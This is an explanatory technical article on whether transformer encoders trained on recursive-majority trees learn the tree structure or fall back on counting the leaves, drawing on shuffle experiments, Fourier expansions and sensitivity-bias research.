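# Do transformer encoders trained on tree-structured tasks compute the tree or ignore the order of the input?

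## What is a tree-structured task, and what is a shortcut on one?

A tree-structured task is a problem whose answer comes from combining inputs in groups, then combining the results of those groups until one value remains. For example, to evaluate (2 + 3) × (4 + 1), we compute the two sums and then multiply them. The inputs at the bottom of the tree are its leaves, and the final value at the top is its root. Moving the brackets can change the root even though the leaves stay the same.

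Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, can learn such tasks from examples. The examples often contain only inputs and final answers, not the intermediate steps. A network may therefore learn to compute the tree, or it may learn a cruder rule that agrees with the tree most of the time, such as counting how many leaves have a certain value. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026), in *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, trained small transformers on a tree task and found that the networks learned something very close to counting.

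### Recursive majority

Their task was recursive majority. Every leaf of the tree holds a 0 or a 1, and each node above the leaves takes the value that at least two of its three children hold, up to the root. *Improved bounds for the randomized decision tree complexity of recursive majority* (Magniez, Nayak and colleagues, 2013) defines the task by recursion on the height *h* of the tree. At height 0 there is one leaf, and its value is the answer. At any greater height, the 3^*h* leaves split into a first, second and last third, each third is a tree of height *h* − 1, and the root is the majority of the three results.

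Computer scientists were interested in the function long before transformers existed, because it was one of the earliest cases where a randomised procedure could find the answer after reading fewer inputs, on average, than a deterministic one needs. In Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar's educational interpretation, a leaf is a concept that a student has or has not mastered, and a more advanced concept counts as mastered when most of its prerequisites are.

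Nine leaves are enough to show why the grouping matters.

| Leaves | Leaf sum | Group majorities | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) (1,1,0) (0,0,0) | 4 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1,1,1) (1,0,0) (0,0,0) | 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

The leaf sum, meaning the number of leaves whose value is 1, is four in both rows, but the roots differ. A rule that uses only this sum gives both rows the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020), a survey of voting rules, likens two-layer majority to an electoral college. Here there are three states with three voters each. Four votes win if two states have two each, but lose if three of them are in one state.

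The best possible counting rule answers 1 when at least five of the nine leaves are 1, and it is wrong on 54 of the 512 possible inputs, or about 10.5 per cent. The root is always 0 with three ones or fewer and always 1 with six or more, so the rule fails only on inputs with four or five ones. There are 126 ways to place four ones, and in 27 of them the root is 1. There are also 126 ways to place five ones, and in 27 of those the root is 0.

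A function is permutation-invariant if shuffling its inputs never changes its output; the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) call such functions symmetric. When the inputs are zeros and ones, a function is permutation-invariant exactly when it depends only on the leaf sum, because any two inputs with equal sums are rearrangements of each other. Recursive majority isn't permutation-invariant, but swapping leaves within a group or swapping whole groups doesn't change its output. For given leaf values, the output depends only on which leaves share a group, and nine leaves can form three groups of three in 280 ways.

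No weighted vote over the leaves can reproduce recursive majority either. In *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004) note that the permitted shuffles can move any leaf to any other leaf's place, so all the leaves have equal power. They also note that the only weighted vote with this property is the plain majority of all the leaves, which is a different function from recursive majority.

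This is why we distinguish order from structure. A rule is structure-dependent if its output depends on which inputs share a group in the tree. A rule that copies the first leaf is sensitive to order, since shuffling can put a different value first, but its output doesn't depend on the grouping. A model can therefore fail to compute the tree even when it uses the order of its input.

### What an encoder does with order

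The models are transformer encoders, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The input is a sequence of tokens, here one per leaf, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors, and each layer has two steps. In the attention step, every position receives a weighted average of vectors from all positions, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. In the feed-forward step, the same small network processes each position's vector separately. Information therefore moves between positions only through attention.

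Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *BERT*, got a single answer out of many vectors by placing an extra token, called CLS (short for "classification"), at the front of the input and using its final vector to represent the whole sequence. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar do the same, using a linear classifier to predict the root from the final CLS vector.

Nothing in this description mentions position, and the consequence is drastic. Take an encoder with *n* leaves, *m* of which are 1. Before the first layer there are only three distinct vectors, one for CLS, one shared by every 1-leaf and one shared by every 0-leaf. Say that attention at the CLS position gives weight *a* to CLS itself, *b* to each 1-leaf and *c* to each 0-leaf, and that these tokens contribute the vectors *u*, *v* and *w*. The CLS position then receives

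(*a u* + *m b v* + (*n* − *m*) *c w*) / (*a* + *m b* + (*n* − *m*) *c*).

For a given length, that expression varies between inputs only through *m*, the leaf sum. The same is true of the leaves. All 1-leaves receive the same average, as do all 0-leaves, so after the layer there are still only three distinct vectors, and each depends on the input only through *m*. The feed-forward step maps equal vectors to equal vectors, so the argument repeats for every later layer. The final CLS vector is therefore a function of the leaf sum, and the encoder must give both rows of the table the same answer.

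The general result holds for any input vectors, not only binary leaves. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, prove that a transformer block without positional information is permutation-equivariant, meaning that shuffling the input vectors shuffles the output vectors in the same way and doesn't otherwise change them. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) adds that the result of attention for a given token, which here is CLS, is invariant, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, extends the equivariance by induction to the whole stack and concludes that such a model cannot solve any task where order matters. This holds for encoders. In a decoder, the variant common in text generators,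 each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, which gives the model some information about order.

Vaswani and colleagues supplied the missing information with positional encodings, vectors that depend only on a token's place in the sequence and are added to the token's own vector. They used sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths. Two 1-leaves in different places now have different vectors, so attention can distinguish them. For example, the fourth leaf's attention can fall almost entirely on leaves four, five and six, as the second group's vote requires. Yun and colleagues prove that trainable positional encodings remove the equivariance restriction, and that transformers with them can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain. Their proof uses more layers as the approximation gets finer, so it implies little about a four-layer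 network.

Positional encodings let an encoder use order but don't force it to. Suppose the first attention layer gives every position equal weight. The CLS position then receives the average of the token vectors plus the average of the positional vectors. The second average is the same for every input of a given length, shuffled or not, so later layers can work from only the leaf sum and a constant, without using order.

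A theorem by Cirrincione does not establish that training rules this out for a majority tree whose leaves are independent coin flips. Under certain conditions, it guarantees that learned positional encodings give every position a distinct vector wherever the training loss is at its global minimum. One condition is that different positions tend to hold different tokens. English meets this condition, since first words differ from second words, but the majority tree does not, because every position has the same distribution. Even if the positional vectors were distinct, later layers might not use them.

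In *Trees in Transformers*, He, Sedoc and Rodu (2021) constructed a one-layer transformer that recovers the shape of any tree up to a fixed input length, using vectors whose size grows exponentially with that length. They noted that being able to represent the tree does not mean a transformer will learn it when nothing in training rewards doing so. So they trained transformers to rewrite trees by simple rules. When the rule was to add the parent's value to each node, models with ordinary positional encodings reached 99.97 per cent on the paper's corrected measure of accuracy, compared with 100 per cent for models that received each node's place in the tree directly. When the rule also added the grandparent's value, both kinds of model scored only 13 to 14 per cent, so the difficulty evidently was not only in working out the tree's shape.

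### What the training signal contains

In those rewriting tasks the correct output is a whole tree, so the model gets feedback on every node. Recursive majority usually provides much less feedback. Under root-only supervision, training supplies the correct root value for each input but none of the intermediate values. For the first row of the table, that is a single 1. Intermediate supervision also supplies the correct values of subtrees or steps, which for the same row are the three group majorities 1, 1 and 0.

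The difference grows with the size of the tree. A majority tree with 729 leaves has 364 nodes above the leaves, and root-only supervision labels only one of them. The other 363 values can be computed from the leaves if the rule and the grouping are known, but a model under root-only supervision has to learn both from the root labels. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar also tried the richer signal, by marking the end of every subtree in the input and training the model to predict each subtree's majority at its mark.

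### Three meanings of "shortcut"

A shortcut, in the usual sense, is a rule that scores well on the training distribution without carrying out the intended computation. But the word has at least three meanings in the literature, and they need different tests.

Counting the leaves of a majority tree gives the wrong label on 54 of the 512 nine-leaf inputs. If the leaves are fair coin flips, each of those 54 inputs is as likely as any other, so no special test set is needed to find the errors. The labels contain no noise, so a model that scores below 100 per cent on fresh examples from the training source is not computing the tree exactly. The score alone does not show which rule the model follows instead.

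A different kind of rule is perfect on the training distribution but fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) made this the standard sense of "shortcut". In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so the network learns the locations. It does very well on new pictures with the same layout (in-distribution) but can only guess once the shapes move (out-of-distribution). The same can happen on a tree-like task with brackets. If every training string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets also nests properly, a model can score perfectly by counting, but it will then accept a closing bracket followed by an opening one. Testing on more of the same data cannot expose such a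 rule. Counting on majority trees hardly qualifies as a shortcut by this definition, because it makes errors even on the training distribution.

Another kind of shortcut is exact computation in fewer layers than one might expect. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) study machines that read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a state at each step. They call a network a shortcut if it reproduces all the states correctly with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. One example is parity, which is whether the number of ones so far is odd. The obvious method flips a bit at every 1, but a single transformer layer can count the ones with attention and take the remainder after division by two in the feed-forward step. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes a counterpart for trees,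 in predicting the next token of sequences that a grammar generates. The full method passes information up the tree and back down level by level. When the shape of the tree is fixed and known in advance, one final block can do the whole downward pass at once. Likewise, a four-layer encoder that correctly evaluated a six-level majority tree would be taking a shortcut in this sense while still computing the tree.

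An exact method can turn into a brittle rule if the model learns only part of it. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers on parity with ones and zeros equally likely, then tested them on a different proportion of ones, and accuracy fell. They think the models count the ones and then take the remainder, but never learned the remainder for counts that were rare in training. A network that had learned the whole method would not make these errors, so whether an encoder computes the tree or ignores the order is mainly a question about the other two kinds of shortcut: counting that makes mistakes on ordinary majority trees, and counting that passes every ordinary test on brackets but fails new ones.

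## What do encoders trained only on the root label learn on majority trees?

Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar trained encoders only on root labels. The encoders predicted the root about as well as a small network given only the leaf sum, and shuffling the encoders' inputs made almost no difference. The experiment, published in March 2026, is small, but the pattern held at all four tree depths.

### Why education researchers trained models on majority trees

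The experiment comes from research on knowledge tracing, which uses a student's earlier answers to estimate the probability that they will answer the next question correctly (Karbasi, Saiedi and colleagues, 2026, *Does Deep Knowledge Tracing Learn Semantic Relations Between Knowledge Components?*). Each question belongs to one or more skills, and an answer on one skill can change the prediction for another. In an early example, answers about where a line crosses the x-axis changed a neural network's predictions for exercises about the y-axis.

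Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar worry about models that look accurate while ignoring which prerequisites a student has mastered. If a student is stuck on a topic because one prerequisite is missing, a model that tracks only how much the student has mastered overall may predict the next answer well, but a teacher can't learn from it which prerequisite to teach.

This is hard to check with real student records because nobody knows exactly how the skills depend on each other. Karbasi and colleagues trained a network on three sets of records from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system, and measured how strongly a correct answer on each skill favoured a correct answer on every other skill. These relations matched the similarity of the question texts only weakly and inconsistently, so they don't mainly reflect meaning. They could still be the right relations for predicting answers, since similar wording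 is only a proxy for real dependence.

The experimenters know a majority tree's rule, its grouping and the correct answer for every input. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar chose majority because requiring every prerequisite would be too strict for a real curriculum, and requiring only one would be too lenient. Real classroom records are noisier than this task's data, which makes learning harder, but they also contain answers on intermediate skills, which root-only supervision leaves out.

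### The design

The trees have depth 3, 4, 5 or 6, which means 27, 81, 243 or 729 leaves. Each leaf is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The grouping never changes, so a model has only one tree to learn at each depth. Flipping every leaf flips every majority above it, so exactly half of all inputs have root 1, and guessing scores 50 per cent.

Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar trained a new encoder for each depth. Each encoder had four layers, vectors of width 128, four attention heads (attention computations that run side by side) per layer, and about 794,000 parameters. They trained it on 20,000 examples, stopping after 15 passes through them without improvement, and tested it on 5,000 others. Memorising the training set would not help much on the test, because even at depth 3 there are 2^27 (about 134 million) possible inputs, so on average fewer than one test input would also have appeared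 in training.

The parameter count suggests that the positional encodings were fixed, as in Vaswani and colleagues' original design. Four standard layers of this width already have about 793,000 parameters, and learning a separate vector for each of 729 positions would add another 93,000. If the encodings were fixed, the encoders did not have to learn to tell positions apart, because each position had a different vector from the start.

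The network's four layers were also enough to compute one level of the tree per layer at depths 3 and 4. In each layer, attention can bring together the values of three children, and the feed-forward step can take their majority. At depths 5 and 6, an encoder would have to handle more than one level in some layer.

Each encoder was tested on trees of the same depth as its training trees. Deeper trees would have tested both whether the model had learned the tree and whether it could handle longer inputs. Longer inputs have positions that the model never saw in training, and it may fail on those even if it handles the training length well. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) gives an example with nested brackets of limited depth. Small transformers learned the task when training and test inputs had the same size, but not when they were trained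 on short inputs and tested on inputs up to eight times as long as the longest training input. Results on longer inputs also depended heavily on the type of positional encoding, and different tasks needed different types. Testing at the training depth rules out unfamiliar lengths as an explanation for a poor score.

### The accuracies

The sum-only baseline is a small network that predicts the root label from the leaf sum alone, without access to how the leaves are grouped.

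| Depth | Leaves | Encoder (%) | Sum-only baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| 4 | 81 | 75.8 | 75.7 |
| 5 | 243 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| 6 | 729 | 68.4 | 68.3 |

The largest gap between the two columns is 0.3 percentage points. With 5,000 test examples, an accuracy in this range has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so chance could easily produce these gaps. Accuracy falls in both columns as the trees get deeper, because the leaf sum predicts the root less well.

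Two rules with equal accuracy can make different predictions. If each is right on 75 per cent of inputs, they could disagree on as many as half, provided they are never wrong on the same input. But an unrelated rule would be unlikely to match the baseline so closely at four different depths.

The accuracies are also evidence against the possibility that the encoders compute the lowest level of the tree correctly and then count the results. The majority of three fair coin flips is itself a fair coin flip, and separate groups are independent, so an encoder that did this would be left with an ordinary majority tree one level shallower, and would score what counting scores on that tree. At depth 3 that is 89.5 per cent, the accuracy of counting on nine leaves, but the encoder scored 79.7. At depths 4 and 5 it is about 80 and 76 per cent, four to five points more than the encoders scored. At depth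 6 it is only about 70.6 per cent, so the evidence there is weaker. At least on the three smaller trees, the encoders seem not to have reliably learned even the first step of the intended computation.

### The shuffle results

Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar then shuffled the leaves of the test inputs at random, kept the old labels, and measured accuracy again.

| Depth | Encoder, original order (%) | Encoder, shuffled (%) | Sum-only baseline (%) |
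|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| 5 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 70.5 |
| 6 | 68.4 | 68.2 | 67.7 |

They report changes of at most 0.3 points in either direction. At depth 3, an encoder they trained the same way for a later comparison showed no change to one decimal place. Shuffling does damage the information the task depends on, since an exact tree evaluator's accuracy against the original labels falls to between 56 and 66 per cent on the shuffled inputs.

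Shuffling cannot change the baseline's predictions, because it leaves the sum unchanged. It may change some of the encoders' predictions. A change of 0.2 points in accuracy is a net change of ten examples out of 5,000, but more than ten predictions may have flipped, with gains and losses cancelling out.

### What the authors conclude

Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar conclude that, with this training setup, the encoder learns a predictor "dominated by" permutation-invariant information such as the leaf sum. It does not appear to use its positional encodings to recover the groups of three. This conclusion fits the evidence well. They also claim more broadly that training "converges" to a permutation-invariant shortcut, which is a lot to infer from one reported accuracy per depth.

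For education, they recommend that knowledge-tracing benchmarks test whether a model responds to the structure of prerequisites, as well as measuring the usual accuracy on unseen answers. This seems sound even if real models turn out to behave differently from these encoders, because accuracy alone could not show that difference.

Their claim is about the solution that training found. They expressly do not claim that transformers cannot represent the task. No known theorem rules out such a representation, and the same four-layer architecture later exceeded 99 per cent at depths 3 and 4 when they marked the subtrees in the input and supervised the subtrees' values.

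Networks also fail to learn functions they can represent on other tasks, such as parity, which is deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. A transformer with suitable weights can compute parity, but training consistently fails to find those weights. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, explain this failure using sensitivity, the number of single bits in an input whose flipping would change the output. For parity, flipping any bit of any input changes the output. They prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely compute functions with some low-sensitivity inputs, and that functions with too few inputs of sensitivity zero are unlearnable in their setting.

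This explanation does not seem to apply to recursive majority. A child's value decides its parent's only when the other two children disagree, which happens half the time. On average, 1.5 of the three children are therefore decisive, so the average sensitivity grows by a factor of 1.5 with each level. At depth 6, with 729 leaves, it is about 11, compared with about 22 for the plain majority of the same leaves and 729 for their parity. About a third of all inputs to the depth-6 tree have sensitivity zero. By these measures, recursive majority does not look impossible for transformers to learn.

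Transformers readily learn plain majority. Kövér and colleagues found that encoders learn it reliably, and Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers learn it and can apply it to longer inputs. It is also the natural way to guess the root from the leaf sum. An encoder trained on majority trees can therefore get 68 to 80 per cent of the answers right by learning this rule.

### The limits of the design

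The experiment used one architecture and one training-set size, so a wider network or a million examples might have produced a different result. A longer run might have too. Training stopped after 15 passes without improvement, so the experiment could not detect a model that relies on counting for a long time before it begins to use the groups.

The leaves were also all fair coin flips. How well the leaf sum predicts the root label depends on how the inputs are drawn, and someone could choose training examples on which counting does no better than guessing. These runs do not test whether an encoder would then learn the tree or learn nothing.

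Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar don't report how much their results vary across random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Their paper gives accuracies for the same root-only setup in three places. At depth 5 they are 70.7, 70.0 and 70.8 per cent, and at the other depths they differ by no more than 0.3 points. This agreement is reassuring, but it can't replace a proper comparison of seeds, because if only one run in twenty learned to compute the tree, a handful of runs would probably not include one that did.

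Altabaa and colleagues used a broader design, though on other tasks. For each task and input size, they tried training sets of 256 to 65,536 examples, with five seeds for each, and counted the task as solved at that input size if any run passed. To make tasks comparable, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, and set the pass mark at 90. On that scale, the four majority-tree encoders score about 59, 52, 41 and 37, far below the pass mark. But Altabaa and colleagues tested whether training ever finds a solution, while Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar's results mostly show what happened under one training recipe.

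No one seems to have replicated the experiment or published a reply to it by early December 2026. The nearest later work is *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), which reports perfect generalisation on Boolean formulas, modular arithmetic and ListOps, a task of nested operations on lists. It uses a universal transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. Its Boolean formulas also contain brackets and operators, so the grouping is visible in the input. It is therefore a poor test of whether an ordinary encoder can discover the grouping from only the leaves and root labels.

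## Why does counting the leaves predict the root so well?

The encoders did about as well as any counting rule can do on these trees. Liu and colleagues showed this by comparing the encoders with a trained baseline, which might have fallen short of the best counting rule. Their paper doesn't give the exact limit for counting rules, but we can calculate it.

### The best possible counting rule

A permutation-invariant rule can use only the sum of the leaves. For each sum, its best answer is whichever root value is more common among the inputs with that sum. At every depth, the best such rule is therefore the plain majority of all the leaves.

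If every leaf starts at 0 and the leaves are turned to 1 one at a time in random order, every input with *m* ones is equally likely after *m* steps. Turning a leaf to 1 can change the root from 0 to 1 but never back, so the probability that the root is 1 never falls as *m* grows. Flipping every leaf also flips the root, so the probability that the root is 1 with *m* ones equals the probability that it is 0 with *n* − *m* ones, where *n* is the number of leaves. Therefore, when *m* is more than half of *n*, the root is at least as likely to be 1 as 0.

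With nine leaves, this rule is wrong on 54 of the 512 possible inputs. An input with four ones has root 1 only if two groups have two ones each. There are three ways to choose the two groups and three ways to place two ones in each, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 inputs. By symmetry, another 27 inputs have five ones and root 0. The rule is right on the other 458 inputs, or 89.5 per cent.

Depth 3 has about 134 million inputs, so we need a generating function, a polynomial that does the counting for us. In a single group of three, three inputs with two ones and one input with three ones give the value 1. We write this as *A* = 3*x*² + *x*³, where the power of *x* is the number of ones. The inputs that give 0 are *B* = 1 + 3*x*. Multiplying polynomials adds the powers, so it keeps track of the total number of ones. A node has value 1 if all three children do, or if exactly two do, so the polynomial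 one level up is

*A*³ + 3*A*²*B* = 27*x*⁴ + 99*x*⁵ + 84*x*⁶ + 36*x*⁷ + 9*x*⁸ + *x*⁹.

The first coefficient is the 27 from the hand count. Applying the same step again gives the polynomial for 27 leaves. Its coefficients from *x*¹⁴ upwards add up to 54,021,424, the number of inputs on which the root and the majority of the leaves are both 1. There are equally many inputs on which both are 0, so the majority matches the root on 108,042,848 of the 134,217,728 inputs, or 80.5 per cent. About 60 per cent of the errors come from near ties, where 13 or 14 of the leaves are 1. When 14 leaves are 1, the root is 1 only 60.6 per cent of the time.

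Further steps give limits of 75.0, 70.9 and 67.8 per cent at depths 4, 5 and 6. The encoders' scores fell from about 80 to 68 per cent, staying within a percentage point of the limit and slightly exceeding it at depths 4 and 6. The sum-only baseline also slightly exceeded it, although it has no access to the grouping, so the excess is presumably due to chance in the sampling of test examples.

### The root as a polynomial in the leaves

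The limit falls smoothly as the trees get deeper, and a different calculation explains why. Code each 0 as −1 and each 1 as +1. The majority of three values is then

maj(*a*, *b*, *c*) = ½(*a* + *b* + *c*) − ½*abc*.

If all three values are +1, for example, the formula gives 3/2 − 1/2 = 1, and if exactly one is −1, it gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The formula is the function's Fourier expansion, a weighted sum of products of its inputs. Blais, Tan and Wan (2015), in *An inequality for the Fourier spectrum of parity decision trees*, use this expansion to study how many queries a parity decision tree needs to evaluate recursive majority.

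We can expand a deeper tree by replacing *a*, *b* and *c* with the expansions of the three subtrees. The first part of the formula halves every coefficient in the subtrees. The second part produces only products with at least one leaf from each subtree, so it adds nothing to the coefficients of single leaves. A leaf's coefficient therefore halves at each level, and in a tree of depth *d* every leaf has coefficient 2^−*d*. This agrees with the sum of these coefficients that Blais and colleagues calculate, (3/2)^*d*. The coefficient is also the probability that flipping a leaf changes the root, and *Strong noise sensitivity and random graphs* (2013) gives the same value for that probability.

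At depth 6, each coefficient is only 1/64, so a single leaf matches the root 50.8 per cent of the time. But there are 729 leaves, and all of them are positively correlated with the root. The covariance of the leaf sum with the root is 3^*d* × 2^−*d*, and the standard deviation of the sum is (√3)^*d*, so the correlation is their ratio, (√3/2)^*d*. Each extra level multiplies the signal in the sum by 1.5 and the noise by about 1.73, which lowers the correlation by about 13 per cent.

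| Depth | Correlation of leaf sum and root | Share of the root's variance that the sum explains linearly (%) | Best counting accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65 | 42 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 32 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 24 | 70.9 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 18 | 67.8 |

In deep trees, where the leaf sum roughly follows a bell curve, counting beats guessing by about 40 percentage points times the correlation between the leaf sum and the root. This approximation gives 66.8 per cent at depth 6, a point below the exact value. It is less accurate for small trees, where products of several leaves add more to the score. At depth 10, with 59,049 leaves, counting would still be right about 60 per cent of the time, but its advantage shrinks towards zero as trees get deeper.

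The expansion also shows that the grouping first affects the coefficients of products of three leaves. Single leaves have the same coefficients for all 280 ways of grouping nine leaves. Products of two leaves have coefficient zero, because flipping every leaf flips the root but does not change the product. For a product of three leaves, the coefficient is −1/4 if all three are siblings, −1/16 if each comes from a different group, and zero if only two share a group.

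These differences have a simple meaning. If two of three siblings are 1, their group's value is already 1, and a third 1 adds nothing. The root is then 1 with probability 75 per cent in either case. But if two of the leaves are siblings and the third comes from another group, three ones give a probability of 87.5 per cent, and two ones give 62.5 per cent on average. An encoder has to pick up differences like these to discover the groups from root labels. (Whether 20,000 examples are enough to reveal them is a separate question.)

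### Simple rules and rules that ignore order

The encoders may behave this way because networks tend to learn simple functions, and a weighted sum of the inputs is one of the simplest useful functions. Another possible explanation is that this kind of encoder is biased towards ignoring order. Attention weights are usually close to equal at the start of training, so the CLS position initially receives roughly the average of the leaves.

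Recursive majority can't separate these explanations. The linear formula that predicts the root with the smallest squared error uses the single-leaf coefficients as its weights, and these are all equal. The usual classification loss also leads to equal weights. That loss is convex, so averaging the best weights over every shuffle that preserves the tree can't make it worse, and these shuffles can move any leaf to any other leaf's place. The best linear rule is therefore permutation-invariant under either loss. An encoder that could use positions but learned only linear functions would get the same scores as one that ignored positions, and shuffling its input wouldn't change its accuracy either.

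A tree whose leaves carry unequal weight would distinguish computing the tree from counting the leaves. For example, suppose the root is the majority of three children: a single leaf, a group of three leaves, and a nine-leaf majority tree. In the best linear formula, the single leaf has coefficient 1/2, each leaf in the group has 1/4, and each of the other nine has 1/8, so the formula depends on the leaves' positions.

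On this 13-leaf tree with fair leaves, the best counting rule is still the plain majority, by the same argument as before, and it is right on 82.3 per cent of inputs. A vote with weights 4, 2 and 1, in proportion to the coefficients, is right on 87.0 per cent, and some other weights reach nearly 90 per cent. Evaluating the tree gives the right answer every time. With 5,000 test examples, these scores would be easy to tell apart. An encoder that scored 82 per cent, and whose answers didn't change when its input was shuffled, would be ignoring order. One that scored 87 to 90 per cent, and did worse on shuffled inputs, would probably be using positions without evaluating the whole tree.

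### Why training finds the leaf sum first

Gradient descent changes a network's weights in small steps, each of which reduces the error on the training examples. Early on, when the output is nearly constant, the features that correlate most strongly with the label have the most influence on these steps. At depth 6, the leaf sum has a correlation of 0.42 with the root, while the product of three siblings has a correlation of only 1/64 in absolute value. The sum of all 243 sibling products has a correlation of 0.24 in absolute value, which is a strong signal, but the network has not yet learned which leaves are siblings and so can't pick out the products to add.

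Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) show in *The staircase property* that simple terms can also help a network find complicated ones. They trained a five-layer network on inputs of 30 values, each +1 or −1. When the target was the product of the first ten values, the network learned nothing useful. When the target was the sum *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ and so on, up to the same product of ten, the same network learned it almost perfectly. It learned the terms from shortest to longest, each building on the one before.

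A function has the staircase property if every product of two or more inputs in its expansion contains another product in the expansion with exactly one input fewer. (The full definition also bounds the size of the coefficients.) Abbe and colleagues prove that a suitable network, trained one layer at a time, can learn such functions in time that grows polynomially with the number of inputs and terms. Recursive majority lacks this property because its expansion has single leaves and products of three leaves, but no products of two.

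Later definitions are less strict. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, compare several of them and add their own, the hierarchical staircase, which lets a new term combine a fixed number of earlier terms. Recursive majority meets this definition if that number is three, because every new product at a node combines one term from each child. The network can then, in principle, build the expansion level by level.

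The guarantee is of little use here, though, because the time and data it requires grow with the number of terms. *Parity Decision Tree Complexity is Greater Than Granularity* (2018) points out that terms from different parts of the recursion never cancel, so if each child has t terms, their parent has 3t + t³. This gives 4 terms at depth 1, 76 at depth 2, 439,204 at depth 3 and about 85 quadrillion at depth 4. The proof covers a special network trained one layer at a time, and Ren and colleagues leave ordinary training, where all layers are trained together, as an open problem.

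They also prove that certain networks with a fixed number of layers cannot approximate some functions. The proof only covers functions that get at least a third of their variance from products of √*n* or more inputs. In recursive majority that share is at most (√3/2)^*d*, which is below a third from depth 8 onwards. This result therefore doesn't explain the encoders' failure either.

The low-order correlations that favor counting would also help a network learn the tree if its wiring supplied the groups. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) proves a result of this kind for trees of two-input logic gates. Layer-by-layer gradient descent can learn such a tree with a network wired in the same shape, if every gate that matters is sufficiently correlated with the final label and the inputs are independent and not too predictable. The theorem doesn't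 cover gates with three inputs, but recursive majority meets the corresponding condition on correlations, since a node *j* levels below the root has correlation 2^−*j* with it. A small network that receives only three siblings and is trained to predict the root can do no better than to output their majority, which is the value the next level needs. An encoder's attention covers all the leaves at once, so the encoder has to learn the groups as well.

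### Does a preference for low sensitivity explain it?

Much of the research on the kind of simplicity that transformers favour points to low sensitivity, meaning that flipping one bit of the input rarely changes the output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) provides experimental evidence for this preference and describes sensitivity as a counterpart of smoothness for functions of bits. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) offers a reason for it. Transformers that fit highly sensitive functions must sit in steep minima, where small changes to the weights raise the error sharply.

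This does not apply directly to majority trees, because a transformer that simply minimised average sensitivity would compute the tree rather than the plain majority of the leaves. At depth 6, the plain majority's average sensitivity is about twice the tree's. No function that can only rise when a leaf changes from 0 to 1 has a higher average sensitivity than the plain majority.

Other measures favour counting. Kövér and colleagues find that the distribution of sensitivity across inputs is heavily skewed towards zero in randomly initialised transformers, and they report that this bias persists after training. At 729 leaves, the plain majority has sensitivity zero on 94 per cent of inputs, because flipping one leaf changes the majority only when the vote is nearly tied. The tree has sensitivity zero on only about a third of inputs, so the observed skew looks more like counting.

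A network also produces a graded score before it gives a yes-or-no answer, and the score may matter more. Suppose the score is the best linear formula, in which each leaf has weight 2^−*d*. Kövér and colleagues define the sensitivity of such a score as the sum of the squared changes from flipping each leaf on its own. If the root's two values are one unit apart, this sensitivity is (3/4)^*d* for the linear score and averages (3/2)^*d* for the exact tree, or about 0.2 and 11 at depth 6. A smooth score based on the leaf sum is therefore much less sensitive than the tree, even though the hard vote made from it is more sensitive. So a bias toward low sensitivity could explain why the encoders use the leaf sum, but only if it acts on the score or on the whole distribution.

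Recent experiments suggest that this kind of preference can keep a transformer from learning the true function even when it scores well. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on inputs with randomly flipped bits but kept the labels of the clean inputs. The models recovered some majority and parity functions. They usually failed to recover random functions of a few bits, even though their accuracy on noisy data was nearly the best possible. These failures were most common when the best rule for noisy inputs was less sensitive than the true function. The researchers also built a case in which the models settled on a wrong rule that scored about as well as the right one on noisy data. Adding a penalty on sensitive solutions allowed the models to escape the wrong rule.

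The majority-tree encoders had clean inputs, so noise can't explain why they counted. In noisy data, however, counting could be the right choice. If each leaf is flipped with probability *p*, a product of *k* leaves keeps only (1 − 2*p*)^*k* of its correlation with the root, so products of three weaken much faster than single leaves. With enough noise, the plain majority of the leaves becomes the most accurate rule, even compared with rules that use the grouping. A model trained on very noisy student records might therefore count because nothing else predicts better.

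## What does shuffling the input show?

Shuffling the leaves of a majority tree changes which leaves share a group, but not how many are 1. An encoder that counts the 1s therefore gives the same answer before and after, while one that computes the tree will often get a different root, so its accuracy against the original labels should fall.

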